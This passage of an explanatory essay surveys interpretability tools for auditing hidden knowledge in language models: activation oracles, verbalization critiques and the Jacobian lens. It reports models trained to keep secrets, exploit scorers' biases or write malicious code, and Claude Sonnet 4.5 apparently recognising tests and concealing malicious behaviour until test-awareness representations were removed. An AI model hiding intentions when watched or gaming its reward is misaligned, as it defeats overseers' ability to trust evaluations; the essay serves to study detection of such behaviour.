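Cywiński and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that methods that read the network's internals gave weaker results because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain nothing about the secret. The weights still contain it, but a probe can't read it until something makes the network use it. The physics simulator is different, because the bribe is part of every state it computes.

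Planted secrets can also be too easy to find. In an earlier draft of the study, the training data for the Taboo and gender models included no unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, which made the internal tools look unrealistically good at finding the Taboo word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten unrelated examples for every one about the secret. They expect secrets that arise in ordinary training to be more spread out in the network, and so harder to find.

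### Asking questions about activations

The logit lens returns a list of words, and somebody still has to work out what they mean. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The procedure is:

1. Run the target model on a text and record one or more activation vectors from a middle layer.
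2. Write a prompt for the oracle with one placeholder for each vector, followed by a question such as "What is this person's favourite food?"
3. At an early layer, add each vector v to the oracle's own activation h at that placeholder, after scaling v to the same length as h. The new activation is h + ‖h‖v/‖v‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The training used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions that the target model had received at the start of a conversation, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to guess the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. Training an oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters took the equivalent of 90 hours on a single high-end processor. This is a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train such a model, so an oracle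 would easily meet Christiano and colleagues' requirement that a solution be competitive.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models without training the oracles on any models with secrets. The oracles identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles also did at least as well as the best prompting method on two of the three kinds of secret.

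In another test, an oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, on a prompt unrelated to the fine-tuning. An auditor with the oracle's answers could usually identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. The average score was two out of five, about the same as for an earlier specialised method. A higher score would have required the auditor to notice that something was wrong with the model.

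A 21% success rate on a secret word is well above chance, but the oracle was still wrong about four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracles often guess incorrectly and aren't trained to express uncertainty, so a guess can sound just like a well-founded answer. An employer who asked an oracle whether somebody had bribed Alice would need other evidence before acting on the reply.

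### Whose knowledge the description contains

An activation oracle is a reporter in Christiano and colleagues' sense, but it also knows a great deal itself. If a target model reads an athlete's name and the oracle says that she plays basketball, the oracle may have read her sport from the target's activations, or it may have worked out only her name from them and already known her sport.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested which of these happens with two earlier describing methods. They first gave an ordinary copy of the model the same factual questions and the original text, but no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, this copy and the better of the two methods were both right 64% of the time. On a second model the copy did better, with 68% against 61%. They also trained a network to reconstruct the text from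 the activations, and answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the better method's on most of the questions. A describing model could therefore pass these tests without learning anything that the text didn't already reveal.

To get facts that only the target model had learned, they then invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the target on their biographies. Without this training, the describing models got every question wrong. In another version, they gave people real attributes at random, so a person's name did not indicate their country or favourite food. The describing model's answers fitted the usual associations of the name better than they fitted what the target had learned.

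Perhaps the clearest result came from reversing the arrangement, so that the describing model had information about the invented people and the target didn't. A faithful description of the target would contain none of that information. The trained method still gave the "right" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, so it was attributing the describing model's information to the target.

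This criticism came before the activation oracles, and Karvonen and colleagues tried to answer it with their own version of the random-attribute test. They taught a target model the biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave it only a person's name and asked an oracle that had never seen the biographies questions about that person. For the models with public weights, accuracy rose from about 5% with no oracle training to about 14% with the full training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The names carried no information and the oracle didn't know the facts, so some of the correct answers must have come from the activations.

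But the models with public weights could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what the models could say. Karvonen and colleagues think the activations may not have represented the facts very robustly, since the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

The two sets of results are compatible. Describing models can read some facts from activations, but a fluent and correct description isn't good evidence that they did. If a planning model's text about plan B left out the bribe, a describing model that reconstructed the text would report that everything was fine, as would a person who had read the text.

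*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a reason the oracles are hard to evaluate. It also finds faults in two parts of their training data, and suggests using activations from several layers and text written by the target model. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that needs no labels, which nobody has yet found. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second personality inside the target model to report what the model knows. This avoids a mismatch between the knowledge of two separate models, but the original problem remains because the second personality could still learn to give whichever answers its trainers would believe.

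### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which reads activations using only the network's own weights. No second model describes the activations, so its knowledge can't be confused with the network's. A small change to an activation in a middle layer changes the scores the network gives to words, both at that point in the text and later. The researchers measured these effects in 1,000 prompts and averaged them to get one matrix, J, for each layer. The lens multiplies an activation by J, applies the network's usual final step and lists the words with the highest scores.

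Averaging across prompts is meant to show what an activation disposes the model to say in general, rather than its effect on one sentence. In a made-up example, increasing an internal quantity by one raises the score for "bribe" by 3 in one prompt and by 1 in another, so the average effect is 2. If the quantity has a value of 4 in a new prompt, it contributes 8 to the score for "bribe", whether or not the model is about to say the word.

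In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed the model detecting a bug in some code, identifying a protein's function from its raw sequence and recognising a hidden instruction in a search result. The readable representations also seem to affect how the model works. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but had difficulty with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, compares these representations with the small part of brain activity that people can describe and deliberately use.

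Most of the model's features lie outside this readable set. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise. It is also designed to detect concepts that correspond to a single *token* (a word or part of a word), though the researchers have extended it to some longer phrases. Averaging over prompts can also hide a quantity's effect. If a quantity raises the score for "bribe" by 3 in half of all prompts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its average effect is zero, so the lens would show nothing even though the quantity matters in every prompt.

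These gaps matter because the lens finds only what the network is already disposed to say. Predicting text gives a language model Christiano's "last mile" from representation to description for a great many facts. But the lens would miss a fact that influences the model's choices and never affects what it might say.

The suppression experiments give some reason to hope that the lens can reveal plans, because complex reasoning seems to depend on the part the lens can read. If a model had to work out step by step that bribing Alice would raise her rating, the lens would have a reasonable chance of showing it, but it might miss such plans if training had made them automatic.

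### Reading a model in use

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, while testing how it behaves under pressure. Words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the readings when the model's output contained nothing so explicit. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed the representations behind these two words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had otherwise concealed. This is better evidence than a list of words because it connects the readings to the model's behaviour, but it would be weaker if removing unrelated representations had a similar effect.

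The lens also worked on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the preferences of the systems that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code. The researchers knew what was wrong with these models, so they could tell that the words fit.

They have no such check for an ordinary reading of Sonnet 4.5. A reading of "manipulation" might mean that the model intends to manipulate somebody, has noticed somebody else doing so, or expects a character in the scenario to try. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem with the film expert in a less capable model.

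Independent confirmation is still limited. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the views of Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the research. Their expertise is more relevant to the comparison with the brain than to whether a particular reading of Claude is correct. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reproduces a small example on a model whose weights are public, and anyone can look at readings from other public models online. These public models make it possible to test whether the method works in general.

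Testing the readings of Sonnet 4.5 itself is harder, because the lens needs the network's weights. Cywiński and colleagues point out that before a model's release, outside auditors can usually only send it prompts and read its replies. Auditors could still test some of a reading's implications. For example, if a model behaves better because it recognises a test, its behaviour should get worse as the test becomes more realistic. But its behaviour might also change because the scenario had changed, and the auditors couldn't look inside the model to find out which explanation was right.
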